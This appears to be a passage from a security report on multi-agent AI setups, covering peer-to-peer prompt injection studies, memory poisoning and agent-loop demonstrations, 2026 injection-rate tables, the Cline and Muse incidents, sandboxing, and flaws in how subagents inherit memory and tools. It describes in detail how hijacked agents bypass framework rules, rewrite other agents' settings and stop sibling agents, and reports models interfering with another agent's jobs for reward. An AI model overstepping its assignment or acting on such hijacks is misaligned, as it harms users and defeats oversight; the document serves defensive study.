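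The most effective single version of the poisoned document worked on 14 of the 18 models, while the most effective single version of the peer attack worked on all 18. The lenient definition therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between the two routes.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety rules to them than to people. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the tests differed in more than the sender. The receiving agent existed only to carry out the other agent's instructions and return the results, and a model in that role might have obeyed a user just as readily. The direct and document attacks also surrounded the hostile command with manipulative wording, which may have alerted some models. In the two-agent test, the first agent passed on the command without that wording.

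At least three explanations fit the 100% result: trust in peers, obedience to an assigned role, and the loss of suspicious wording as the request passes between agents. A better test would send the same plain request to the same receiving agent, attributing it to a user in half of the runs and to an agent in the other half.

The set-up was artificial in other ways. The researchers put the whole hostile instruction in one passage of the document so that the search was more likely to retrieve all of it. They also gave the agents minimal system prompts, which asked for efficient and secure work, to measure the models' own defences. Detailed security instructions might have made the agents more resistant.

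The experiment's artificial role is a weaker objection than it looks, though, because the coder on the developer's laptop has much the same job as the receiving agent. It takes assignments from the orchestrator and carries them out in a shell, and the developer would be annoyed if it questioned every one. It hardly matters to the developer whether the coder obeys because it trusts its peers or because its role requires it.

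A supplementary test with narrower tools suggests that this obedience has limits. For three of the models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers replaced the open terminal with a tool meant only for checking network connections. The direct and document attacks still succeeded, because the models passed on extra commands hidden in the tool's input. The peer attack failed on all three, because the receiving agent used only the network address from the request. When the researchers switched to a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the peer attack succeeded on all three models again.

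Lupinacci and colleagues call the underlying flaw "capability implies permission", meaning that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. The narrow tool fits this description well. It suggested a harmless reading of the request but did not make the receiving agent any more suspicious.

### Memory, loops and checks in the wrong place

Both experiments followed an attack through a single request. The security company Trail of Bits studied attacks that unfold over several requests. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* describes its working demonstrations, built mainly around a web-reading agent and a code-running agent on Google's Agent Development Kit. Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible and help find weaknesses in a design, but they don't measure how often the attack would work.

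In the memory demonstration, a hostile page gets a web agent that can save the user's preferences to store a false one about how to handle code. Nothing harmful happens until the user later asks for a different page, when the stored preference causes the web agent to send code from that page to be executed. Somebody investigating the second request would find no trace of the hostile page in it. The developer's team has a similar weakness in its shared notes, which the web reader writes and the coder reads. An entry that looks like a standing instruction from the developer could still be there the next morning. Trail of Bits suggests limiting memory to a few predefined values where possible. A weather assistant, for instance, could store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as a preferred unit.

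In another demonstration, the agents form a loop in which the code agent can create web pages, and the web agent can read them and send work back to the code agent. An attacker who gets the code agent to act once can use it to produce new hostile content for the web agent, which then plants a lasting false preference.

The developer's team has no such loop if it holds only the privileges its work requires. But a single unnecessary privilege, such as letting the coder use the developer's code-hosting key, would create one. The coder could then post text on the project's public website, where the web reader would find it the next morning and record it in the notes.

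Trail of Bits also shows how a check inside a single agent can fail. The web agent in this example uses a model to screen web content before acting on it. The designers assumed that hostile content would come only from web pages, so text hidden in the link itself bypasses the check. More broadly, the company objects that hostile data can come from the environment, users or other agents, and that an attacker can manipulate an agent into giving false reports about security. If the web reader on the laptop were responsible for declaring bug reports safe, the orchestrator would be relying on the most exposed agent. Trail of Bits recommends putting checks in the software that coordinates the agents, and making those checks independent of any model.

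Limiting where code can run doesn't remove the problem either. In another demonstration, a hostile page corrupts the web agent's memory. The web agent then reads private medical records and passes them to the code agent, which sends them out. The code agent doesn't need its own access to the files, because the web agent gives it the records.

### Injection rates in 2026

The success rates from both 2025 experiments are out of date, because the newest models tested date from the middle of that year and developers have since made their models much harder to hijack. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures in its system cards, which report a laboratory's tests of a new model. Many of the figures come from attacks by Gray Swan, a security company. The table draws on accounts of the cards in VentureBeat, by the agency Digital Applied (2026), and in two articles from The Decoder, *Claude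 Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model and date | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
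| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks adapted to the model | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Coding, with attacks adapted to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

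The tests and the number of attempts differ, so the rates are not all comparable, but the improvement is large. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about a third of the time within ten attempts, while Gray Swan's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2% of cases after fifteen. Other system cards from 2026 also report improvement. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection.

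The February results for Opus 4.6 show that a model's vulnerability depends heavily on its environment. It never failed in a restricted coding environment, but failed more often than not on a graphical interface when the attacker could keep trying. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks delivered directly in conversation rarely worked, while those arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A web reader receives nearly all its text through tools and outside content. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

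Anthropic released the newest models in the series, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems.

A low injection rate means only that an agent rarely obeys hostile text from outside, which is just part of the risk to a team of agents. In Triedman and colleagues' experiments, ordinary injection succeeded only 0 to 1% of the time, but control-flow hijacking still worked. This comparison somewhat understates the newer models' resistance, because a rate of 0.41% against attacks adapted to the model is far stronger evidence than 1% against three stock templates. A model trained to be wary of tool output may also be more careful about which errors it reports. But a coder that receives a plain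 assignment from its orchestrator isn't reading tool output, and these tests don't show how it would respond.

The published tests largely leave this situation out. Anthropic's September card divides its injection results into coding, computer use and browser use, with no category for messages from other agents. Its section on models working in teams appears under capabilities, not safety. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in indirect injection, and they describe the risk as coming from external sources such as emails, documents and code repositories.

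Some research puts agents under pressure from other agents, though not to run code. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) studied agents that act for different people and ask one another for favours. In one scenario, a student who wanted to meet someone at a gathering without revealing their own involvement had an acquaintance's agent host it and invite that person. In another, an adversary had several students' agents each ask about a professor's availability on a different weekday, hoping to piece together the whole week.

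These attacks succeeded less often than others in the paper. The first agent often refused to send the request, or the agent in the middle failed to issue the invitation, which is better behaviour than Lupinacci and colleagues saw in 2025. But in every run, the professor's agent revealed the professor's availability and named the events in the calendar. When the adversary failed to reconstruct the week, it was because of a mistake in reporting or recording the answers. Each request looked harmless on its own, and no agent could see the others' conversations. A coding agent that receives a reasonable-looking assignment without its history is in a similar position.

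No one appears to have published a repeat of either 2025 experiment on the models of late 2026. The developer can therefore find a recent estimate of how often a hostile page will hijack the web reader, but not of how often the coder will run something harmful on the orchestrator's instructions. Repeating Triedman and colleagues' web test with current models would provide the missing estimate, particularly if the testers adapted the false status messages to each team of agents, as Gray Swan adapts its attacks to each model.

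## What ordinary tools can do to the host, and what isolation changes

Even if the coder rarely runs anything harmful, the damage from a single mistake depends on what its tools can access. Each class of tool exposes a different part of the laptop. Most of the tools serve a purpose, so the developer can't simply remove them, but can usually change where they run and what else they can access.

### Running code

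The coder needs a shell to run the library's tests and check whether a fix works. It may also need the shell to install packages the tests depend on, or to run other programs that help explain a failed test. Any program the shell starts can use all the rights of the operating-system account to open files, connect to the network and start further programs, so the shell gives the coder nearly every privilege in the developer's list. If the developer takes away the coder's file editor but leaves the shell, the coder can still change the same files.

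Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, had an arrangement much like the invented developer's. In December 2025 it set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run shell commands. On 17 February 2026 an unauthorised party published an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

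LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of affected machines may be lower, because automated systems download packages too and some people download them more than once. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that nobody received malicious code. But no control prevented the attacker from publishing a much more harmful version.

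Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, attributes the incident to credentials that the bug-sorting agent shared with the release pipeline, the automated process that builds and publishes new versions. According to Cline, however, the agent could read the code and write on bug reports, but it couldn't change the code and didn't hold the publishing keys. It shared a cache with the pipeline, a store of files that speeds up later builds. The pipeline held the keys, and an attacker who controlled the agent could use the cache to take control of the pipeline. The agent's GitHub permissions were modest, so checking them alone would not have revealed this risk.

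Cline also made mistakes in its response. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong npm key and checked the result on a management page that didn't list the exposed one. The attacker used the exposed key eight days later.

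Cline's repairs address each of these failures. It has removed its bug-sorting agents and says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Processes that handle publishing keys no longer use the cache. Publishing to npm no longer relies on a long-lived key that someone could steal, and each new version carries a cryptographic record of the source code and build that produced it. Staff who cancel a key must now test the key itself.

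The attack did not affect Cline's plugin for JetBrains code editors because Cline kept the plugin in a separate repository with its own publishing keys. One incident is thin evidence, but here the separation stopped the attack from spreading, and the shared cache did not. Cline also concluded that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

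### Files and stored credentials

To fix a bug, the coder needs to read and change the files in the project folder. Reading threatens the secrecy of their contents, and writing threatens their integrity. These risks are easy to underestimate on a developer's machine, where passwords and access keys are often stored in ordinary files.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for people who run its coding agent Claude Code, warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials. It lists ten kinds of file to remove or clean first, including saved passwords for code hosting, cloud keys and the settings files where programmers keep database passwords. Some of these files are normally in the user's home folder, but others are stored beside the code. On the invented laptop, an agent with permission to read the project folder (number 5 in the list of privileges) could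 therefore also use the developer's keys (number 11), although nobody granted that. Anthropic suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

Agents sometimes need to use credentials. For example, the mailer has to log in to the developer's email account to send the morning summary. But it doesn't need to have access to the password, which an attacker could copy and keep using after the developer shuts down the agent.

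Anthropic recommends keeping the keys in a proxy, a program that runs outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its request without a key. The proxy checks the destination against a list of approved addresses, adds the key, forwards the request and records it. The agent gets the service's reply but never sees the key.

The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that narrowly limiting a credential reduces the possible harm, and that keeping it out of the agent's reach gives a stronger boundary. This is right about theft but less clearly right about misuse, because a hijacked mailer that can't copy the password can still send a harmful email through the proxy, which adds the password as usual. The developer needs both measures, since the proxy keeps the password from leaving the laptop and a narrow credential restricts what anyone can do with it through the proxy.

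### Logged-in browsers

An agent that books travel or fills in forms may need a browser in which its user is already logged in to websites. The browser stores proof of each login so that the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Anyone who controls the browser can act as the user on those sites without knowing the passwords.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a separate trust zone with its own private data. Ordinary browsers keep these zones apart with the Same-Origin Policy, which stops one site's code from reading another site's data. But the policy restricts websites, and an agent uses the browser as a person does. If it reads a message on one site and then opens another, it can carry information between them, and users often want it to.

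Trail of Bits identifies three other zones: the agent's working context, the wider internet, and the outside servers that usually run the model. Anything the browser shows the agent may go to those servers, where the user can't control it. A logged-in browser can therefore disclose private pages to the model's provider even when nobody attacks it.

MITRE's entry on local agents also covers AI-driven browsers. The simplest protection is a separate browser profile with no saved logins, or with a login only for the site the task requires. The web reader can use an empty profile because the bug reports it reads are public. An agent that manages someone's shopping is harder to protect this way because it needs the accounts to do its job.

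### Settings, memory and other programs

A coding agent may keep a file of the project's conventions between sessions, and a personal assistant may store its user's preferences. An attacker who changes one of these files can influence tasks the agent starts long after the hostile text has gone, as the preference planted in Trail of Bits' earlier demonstration did.

Chat services such as ChatGPT keep users' conversation histories on the company's servers, where other software can't easily alter them. Many agent frameworks store the history and settings on the user's machine, where any program with access to the files can edit them. The best protection is to store settings where the agents can read but not change them. Memory is harder to protect because it is useless if the agent can't add to it. The developer could at least give each agent its own memory and review new entries before they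 take effect.

Agents also need some control over running programs. The coder has to start the tests and stop them if they hang, and an orchestrator may need to cancel a subagent that has gone wrong. A compromised agent can use the same control to stop other agents or the monitor that is supposed to restrain them.

Kanchi tested what agents do with this power in a simulated release pipeline, where two agents using the same model each prepared a software release. Their assignments covered only their own jobs, but the system let either agent cancel or restart the other's. There was no outside attacker and no hostile text. In one series of tests on three models, the tool for interfering was always available, but agents used it that way only when their prompt listed the other agent's jobs among the possible actions. When the prompt also stated the payoff and the agents were competing for reward,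 Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, declined the same opportunity in all 100 runs.

The newer models' restraint is encouraging, but an attacker would try to change that behavior. Kanchi also tested a monitor that compared each action with the written assignment, and it blocked every attempt to interfere. An operating system can enforce a cruder version of this rule by preventing one account from stopping another account's programs. Limits on an agent's memory and on the number of programs it may start also prevent it from exhausting those resources and freezing the machine.

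### Why limits in the framework fail on a shared account

An agent framework is the software that runs each agent's loop and carries out its tool calls. If the developer adds a rule that only the mailer may use the email tool, the framework will refuse the coder's requests for that tool. But the coder also has a shell, and the rule doesn't cover the commands it runs there.

When the coder sends a command to the shell, the framework receives only the text of the command, which it passes to the operating system. The operating system starts a program under the developer's account. From then on, the program sends every request for a file or a network connection directly to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the developer's account may open the mailbox file, and because it may, the file opens. The kernel has no record that four agents share the account, or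 that the framework has a rule about one of them.

A framework can try to recognise dangerous commands before passing them on. This catches many accidents, but so many commands can open the same file that no list of forbidden ones is complete. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that its rules for shell commands miss some forms. It also describes Claude Code's check on commands that delete important folders as "a permission gate, not a sandbox", and directs readers to file system controls instead.

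The coder may also be able to edit the rules through its shell, since a framework usually keeps its settings in files under the same account. NVIDIA argues that newer frameworks that developers can extend and rearrange with plugins can't reliably prevent their own modification, because they are built to be modified. Less flexible frameworks have the same problem whenever an agent can edit their settings.

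*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates that a hijacked coding agent can rewrite the settings of another agent on the same machine, giving that agent powers the user never approved. Willison (2025), in a short commentary with the same title, notes that well-designed agents could by then no longer edit their own settings, but that running several agents together makes such changes possible again. Rehberger recommends isolating each agent's configuration and having agents propose changes to sensitive files before making them.

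Other software on the same user account can also exploit an agent. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, describes a flaw in the Mac app for Muse, a personal agent from Meta that works through accounts its user connects. In September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running under the user's account could take over the agent's session without any of the special permissions that macOS requires for sensitive functions. In the demonstration, the hijacked session on the Mac obtained the location of an iPhone linked to Muse. Meta fixed the flaw within a day.

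Rules in the framework still have some value. If the mailer's only tool sends email, a framework that checks recipients against a fixed list of colleagues will confine the mailer. That protection disappears if the coder can edit the list. When all four agents share an account, the limits on the other three therefore hold only if the coder's shell is confined too.

### What each kind of isolation protects

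The table lists five measures that work outside the agent framework, as they would apply to the coder.

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for each agent | The developer's and other agents' private files, settings and running programs | Files open to every account, and the network |
| A container | Files and programs on the outer machine | Everything inside the container, and the kernel it shares with the outer machine |
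| A virtual machine | The outer machine, even if the kernel inside fails | Everything inside the virtual machine |
| Read-only files | The files' integrity | The files' contents, including any keys |
| Network limits | Data that an attacker wants to send to an unapproved address | Approved addresses, and anything the agent can damage locally |

Separate accounts are the easiest of these to set up, because every ordinary operating system already supports them. If the coder has its own account, the kernel can block programs started from its shell from opening the developer's mailbox. But the developer has to set the file permissions carefully, and the agents still need a place for shared notes, through which one agent can influence another.

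A container gives the programs inside it their own view of files, running programs and the network. Anthropic says the strength of this isolation depends on the set-up. In a strict set-up, the container runs as an ordinary user, has no direct network connection and can't gain administrator powers. It also limits the requests its programs can make to the kernel. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 types of request by default, and developers can block more. The easiest way to weaken a container is to make a sensitive folder on the host visible inside it, and Anthropic specifically warns against sharing folders that hold keys.

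For a single developer, Anthropic also offers a lighter sandbox that uses the operating system's restrictions to limit which folders and websites a command can reach. It needs little setup but, like a container, shares the host's kernel.

Two common methods reduce the dependence on that kernel. The first, gVisor, is a program that intercepts a container's requests and handles most of them itself. By Anthropic's figures, it barely slows pure calculation and makes simple requests about twice as slow. Work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower, which could be a nuisance if the library has thousands of small tests.

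The other way is a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. A flaw in that kernel doesn't directly compromise the host, although the software that runs the virtual machine can have flaws of its own. Anthropic rates the overhead as high, but Firecracker, which runs stripped-down virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of case studies of agents that run continuously, gave each agent its own virtual machine, along with an email account, persistent storage and system-level tools. Separate machines keep the agents out of one another's files, but the agents can still write to one another.

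No sandbox is flawless. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one weakness could have let a Muse user reach Meta's sensitive internal databases.

Read-only files suit an agent that only analyses code, but the coder has to change it. Storing its changes in a separate layer leaves the original files untouched and lets the developer inspect the changes before applying or discarding them. Everything else can go in temporary storage, which is erased when the container stops, along with anything an attacker left there. Changes the developer approves will persist, so this method depends on how well the developer inspects them.

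Network limits are often the most valuable addition for an agent that handles private data. A proxy can block a connection to a stranger's server even if the coder follows planted instructions to send a customer file there. But the agent can still send data to any address on the approved list, and some approved sites let strangers read what it posts. On the invented laptop, for example, if the coder could reach the code-hosting site with the developer's key, it could publish a secret in a comment there. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic also can't inspect what the agent is sending, only where the data appears to be going.

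### When the valuable data are inside

Isolation confines an attack within a boundary but doesn't protect anything else inside it. Triedman and colleagues observed that users put their passwords and logged-in sessions into containers because their agents need them. If the hypothetical developer moved all four agents into one container with the mailbox and the cloud keys, a hijacked coding agent couldn't delete the family photographs elsewhere on the laptop, but it could still read every email and copy every key.

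Meta faced this problem when it launched Muse on 8 September 2026, because an agent that shops and answers messages for someone has to work with that person's accounts. Meta (2026) gives each user a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud, which "houses both the agent and a person's data", and runs the agent in a container inside it. Meta put two components of higher value outside the container but in the same virtual machine. One stores the credentials for the user's accounts. The other, a gate called Sentinel, checks everything the agent sends out and asks for the user's approval when necessary. Muse's team designed the system on the assumption that the agent might be under attack, as Dantuluri and Sundi want every designer to do.

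On 20 November the security company NebuSec published a laboratory demonstration in which a malicious web page defeated these protections. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the page could alter a user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server, without triggering an approval request. The researchers then extended the attack to take full control of the virtual machine, including the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel. They didn't reach the shared server underneath or any other user's machine.

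The immediate causes were flaws in ordinary software. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026), an account in the German trade press, points out that the attack entered through a browser Muse used for a minor task and did not rely on a prompt. Even a model that never obeyed a hostile instruction would have been exposed. Prompt-injection tests would have missed the weakness, so anyone testing an agent also needs to try malicious files and pages on every tool that opens them.

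The design made the consequences worse because the credentials and the gate were in the same virtual machine as the agent's container. Whoever took over the machine had both the credentials and control of the gate meant to stop them from leaving. KIberblick observes that a gate outside the machine would be harder to bypass. It also recommends that any credentials stored inside be short-lived, carry few rights and cover only the accounts the agent needs.

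According to The Hacker News, NebuSec said that each of Muse's controls worked as designed. This is hard to reconcile with KIberblick's report that Sentinel misclassified some outgoing requests. Perhaps NebuSec meant that the design was sound and the faults were in its implementation. Even so, the design had too little redundancy, since no layer made up for the failure of the one before it.

NebuSec says Meta fixed all the flaws before the findings came out. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when The Hacker News and KIberblick reported on the case in late November. The demonstration involved no real users, but it isn't known whether anyone else exploited the flaws before the repairs. Neither outlet reports that Meta has moved the credential store or Sentinel out of the virtual machine. If they are still there, another flaw of the same kind could expose them again.

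The outermost boundary did hold, so a successful attack on one user's agent did not reach other users, which matters a great deal for a service with many of them. But the virtual machine contained nearly everything worth stealing from the user who was attacked.

In the laptop example, the developer can isolate the coder more strictly because it doesn't need personal data. It could work in a virtual machine that contains a copy of the project and no keys. The proxy and any monitor would run outside the virtual machine, under accounts that no agent can use. A hijacked coder could still ruin the copy, but the developer could replace it in minutes. It could also add a harmful change to the library and present it as a bug fix. The developer has to take the coder's changes out of the virtual machine to use them, and if the developer publishes the harmful change without noticing, it will run on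 other people's computers.

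## What subagents inherit from a compromised parent

The developer can put each of the four agents behind its own boundary before work begins. But the orchestrator can start more agents while it works, and nobody sets those up by hand. If forty bug reports arrive overnight, it might start a second web reader and two extra coders. The framework builds each new agent (the child) partly from the agent that asked for it (the parent). If the parent has read a hostile report, the child may start with the report's text in its memory, along with the parent's tools and keys.

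### What the framework copies

A subagent can start with an empty conversation or with a copy of its parent's. According to Anthropic, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code gets a separate context, while a "fork" inherits the parent's full conversation. Forking saves the parent from explaining the task, but it copies everything the parent has read, including text the parent ignored.

A strong model may recognise a hostile bug report and continue its task without obeying it, but the report stays in the conversation. If the agent then forks, the child reads the report too and, if it runs on a weaker model, might obey an instruction that its parent resisted. In July 2026, OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the altered Cline package installed, advised users to run subagents on a cheaper model for heavy or repetitive work.

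A subagent that starts with an empty conversation can still be compromised, because its parent writes its task. A parent that is obeying hostile text can put the attacker's instructions into that task, while a parent that only has the text in its context may leave it out.

Files can also carry instructions to a child. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, gives each child only the goal and background that the parent writes, plus the project's own instruction files, which go into every child's prompt, according to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*. A hijacked coder that edited one of those files could influence every child that later works in the folder. In Agent Zero, another open-source framework, a child has its own conversation but shares stored memory, knowledge and skills with the other agents, according to Agent Zero's *Multi-Agent Cooperation*.

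Subagents usually inherit credentials as well. Hermes children use the parent's API key and credential pool unless the user configures a different provider. OpenClaw gives each configured agent its own credentials but always adds a shared set as a fallback. In July its documentation listed full isolation as "not supported yet". OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, in a copy stored in September, says there is no setting for full isolation. A forked conversation may contain other secrets, because OpenClaw doesn't mask them in the tool output it copies to some forked children.

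Hermes children also get the parent's enabled tools, minus a few such as sending messages and writing to shared memory. The model can't add to them, so a child never gets a tool that its parent lacks. This is called attenuation, and its drawback is that the parent must hold every tool any of its children will need. The developer's orchestrator needs only three privileges, but under this rule it would also need a shell before it could start a coder. OpenClaw lets an administrator make an exception so an agent without a shell can hand work to a named coding agent that has one. The orchestrator then doesn't need its own shell, although a hijacked orchestrator can still ask the coder to use the coder's shell.

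Subagents in mainstream coding tools also inherit their parent's permissions, according to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

### Three rules for parents and children

Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls one agent. They model a team of agents as a tree. The main agent, $a_0$, is at the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. $E$ is the set of parent-child pairs. Each agent $a$ has a role $\rho(a)$, a memory $m(a)$ and a set of powers $\kappa(a)$, such as starting or stopping other agents. For each role $r$, $\tau(r)$ is the set of tools and other resources that the role may use.

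The model has three invariants, which are conditions that a secure framework must always satisfy. The first limits who may stop an agent:

$$\text{Terminate}(a,b) \Rightarrow \text{kill} \in \kappa(a) \ \text{and}\ \big((a,b) \in E \ \text{or}\ a = a_0\big)$$

Agent $a$ may stop agent $b$ only if $a$ has the power to stop agents and is either $b$'s parent or the main agent. Two children of the same parent, called siblings, may not stop each other.

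The second invariant limits memory. Each child has a declared memory mode:

$$m(b) \subseteq \begin{cases} m(a) & \text{full inheritance} \\ \sigma(a,b) & \text{partial inheritance} \\ \varnothing & \text{no inheritance} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma(a,b)$ is the part of the parent's memory that the parent selects for the child. A framework violates the invariant if it declares partial inheritance but copies everything. If it declares full inheritance, it can copy a hostile instruction to every child and still comply. The invariant therefore tests whether a framework follows its declared mode, but someone still has to choose a sensible mode.

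The third invariant covers tools, files and services:

$$\text{Access}(b) \subseteq \tau(\rho(b))$$

Agent $b$ must be able to use only the privileges listed for its role. Suppose $b$ is the second web reader. Its role needs two of the twelve privileges on the developer's laptop, writing to the shared notes (3) and fetching public web pages (4), so $\tau(\rho(b)) = \{3, 4\}$. If the framework gives $b$ a shell on the developer's account and withholds only the power to start subagents, $\text{Access}(b)$ could include eleven privileges (2 to 12), nine more than the role allows.

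Access here means what the agent can do in practice. A framework could grant a coder agent only the five privileges its role needs and still break the invariant if the agent's shell were unconfined. The invariant also depends on a person writing a narrow list of privileges for each role, because a list that allowed everything would still satisfy it.

### Four weaknesses in three frameworks

Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw in a container and compared it with Hermes and Agent Zero. They distinguish long-lived subagents, which stay available for conversation and build up memory, from subagents that do one job and return the result. Of the three, only OpenClaw had long-lived subagents.

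| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory inheritance | Present. Children received the parent's chat history and tool settings | Limited. Children received a prompt written for their role |
| Missing resource limits | Present. Children received every tool except four for managing sessions | Present, but harder to exploit |
| Outdated copies of memory | Present | Present |
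| Termination of siblings | Present | Not applicable, because there were no long-lived subagents |

The researchers demonstrated each weakness on OpenClaw. A subagent with an unrelated job followed a rule the researchers had given only to its parent. Another subagent changed the machine's settings so that a program would start again at the next login. A main agent certified a shared resource as safe after a compromised subagent had altered it. One subagent stopped its sibling when told to.

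The paper describes this as a "stock" OpenClaw deployment, but the researchers had enabled command-line access themselves. That matters most for the second result, which needed a shell, and little for the copying of memory.

Hermes and Agent Zero were harder to exploit partly because their subagents had fewer ways to interact. Hermes also asked the user to confirm commands containing certain keywords. Cai and colleagues object that this shifts the burden to the user and protects the operating system better than workspace files. They think the two frameworks did better mainly because they lacked features, so future versions could introduce the same weaknesses.

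To check whether the results depended on the model, the researchers repeated the attacks with MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five reproduced the core behaviours. Cai and colleagues conclude that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

This is convincing for the framework, which copies the same memory and grants the same tools whichever model is running, but less so for what the child does next. The paper gives no success rates, and a model that resists injection well might ignore a hostile instruction in its inherited memory. The five models are also older than those with the lowest injection rates in 2026.

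### What the developers have changed

Cai and colleagues told the frameworks' maintainers about the problems before publishing in May 2026. OpenClaw has since changed several of its defaults, though some fixes came before the paper.

OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a confined subagent could stop a sibling or redirect it to act with the sibling's own broader permissions, which would make the sibling a confused deputy. The entry rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.3.11 fixed it by letting a subagent control only its own descendants.

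However, when Cai and colleagues tested a version they call 3.13, which appears to be later than the fix, a subagent still stopped its sibling. They attribute this to the agent's reasoning and don't identify the tool it used. It could plausibly have used the shell, because a rule in OpenClaw's control tool would not cover it. OpenClaw now lets only those with authority over a subagent cancel it, and Hermes lets an agent stop and steer only its own descendants.

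Two other repairs dealt with children that inherited too few of their parent's restrictions. GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) reports that a sandboxed OpenClaw session could start a child outside the sandbox, and that OpenClaw now passes the sandbox on. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) reports that, before version 2026.4.22, restricted subagents could start certain child sessions that didn't inherit their limits on depth, number and targets. A secure framework therefore has to pass on all of the parent's restrictions but as little of its memory and power as possible.

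OpenClaw now passes less of a parent agent's memory to its subagents. In May, OpenClaw (2026) limited subagents' default start-up files to two, leaving out the files that describe the user and the agent's stored memories. By October, ordinary subagents started with a clean conversation, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*. Subagents attached to a chat thread still copied the parent's conversation by default, and these are the long-lived agents that most worried Cai and colleagues.

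The tool defaults have changed less. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, a subagent starts with the tool policy of its parent or of the agent it runs as, then loses a fixed list of tools. An administrator can restrict the tools further, but the framework doesn't determine which tools a job requires.

OpenClaw has also loosened its default limit on nested subagents. In July, a subagent could not start its own subagents. By September, the default allowed five levels, with up to five active children per agent. A full tree would have 3,905 descendants, though by default only eight can run at once. Most would start with clean conversations, but each parent would write the tasks for the next level.

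### Why cleaning the parent is not enough

The four weaknesses are worse together than separately. Full inheritance passes the hostile text to the child, and missing limits let the child act on it. Outdated copies preserve the text after someone has removed it from the parent, and the power to stop siblings lets the child shut down an agent that might have noticed the attack.

Suppose the orchestrator reads a hostile entry in the shared notes at 9:00 and forks an extra coder at 9:05. At 9:10 the developer spots the entry, deletes it from the notes and clears it from the orchestrator's memory. The coder is still working from its own copy:

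$$m(b) = m(a)\big|_{t_0}$$

where $t_0$ is the moment of the fork, 9:05. Nothing the developer does to the orchestrator's memory afterwards changes that copy. New safety instructions don't reach it either. If the developer tells the orchestrator at 9:10 that no agent may touch the release files, the coder carries on without knowing.

Inherited context can mislead a subagent without an attacker. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, studied subagents that inherit a conclusion their parent has since replaced. Such a subagent can take the wrong action even when the evidence available to it contains the right answer. In Hu's experiments, inheriting the full conversation harmed some of the smaller models.

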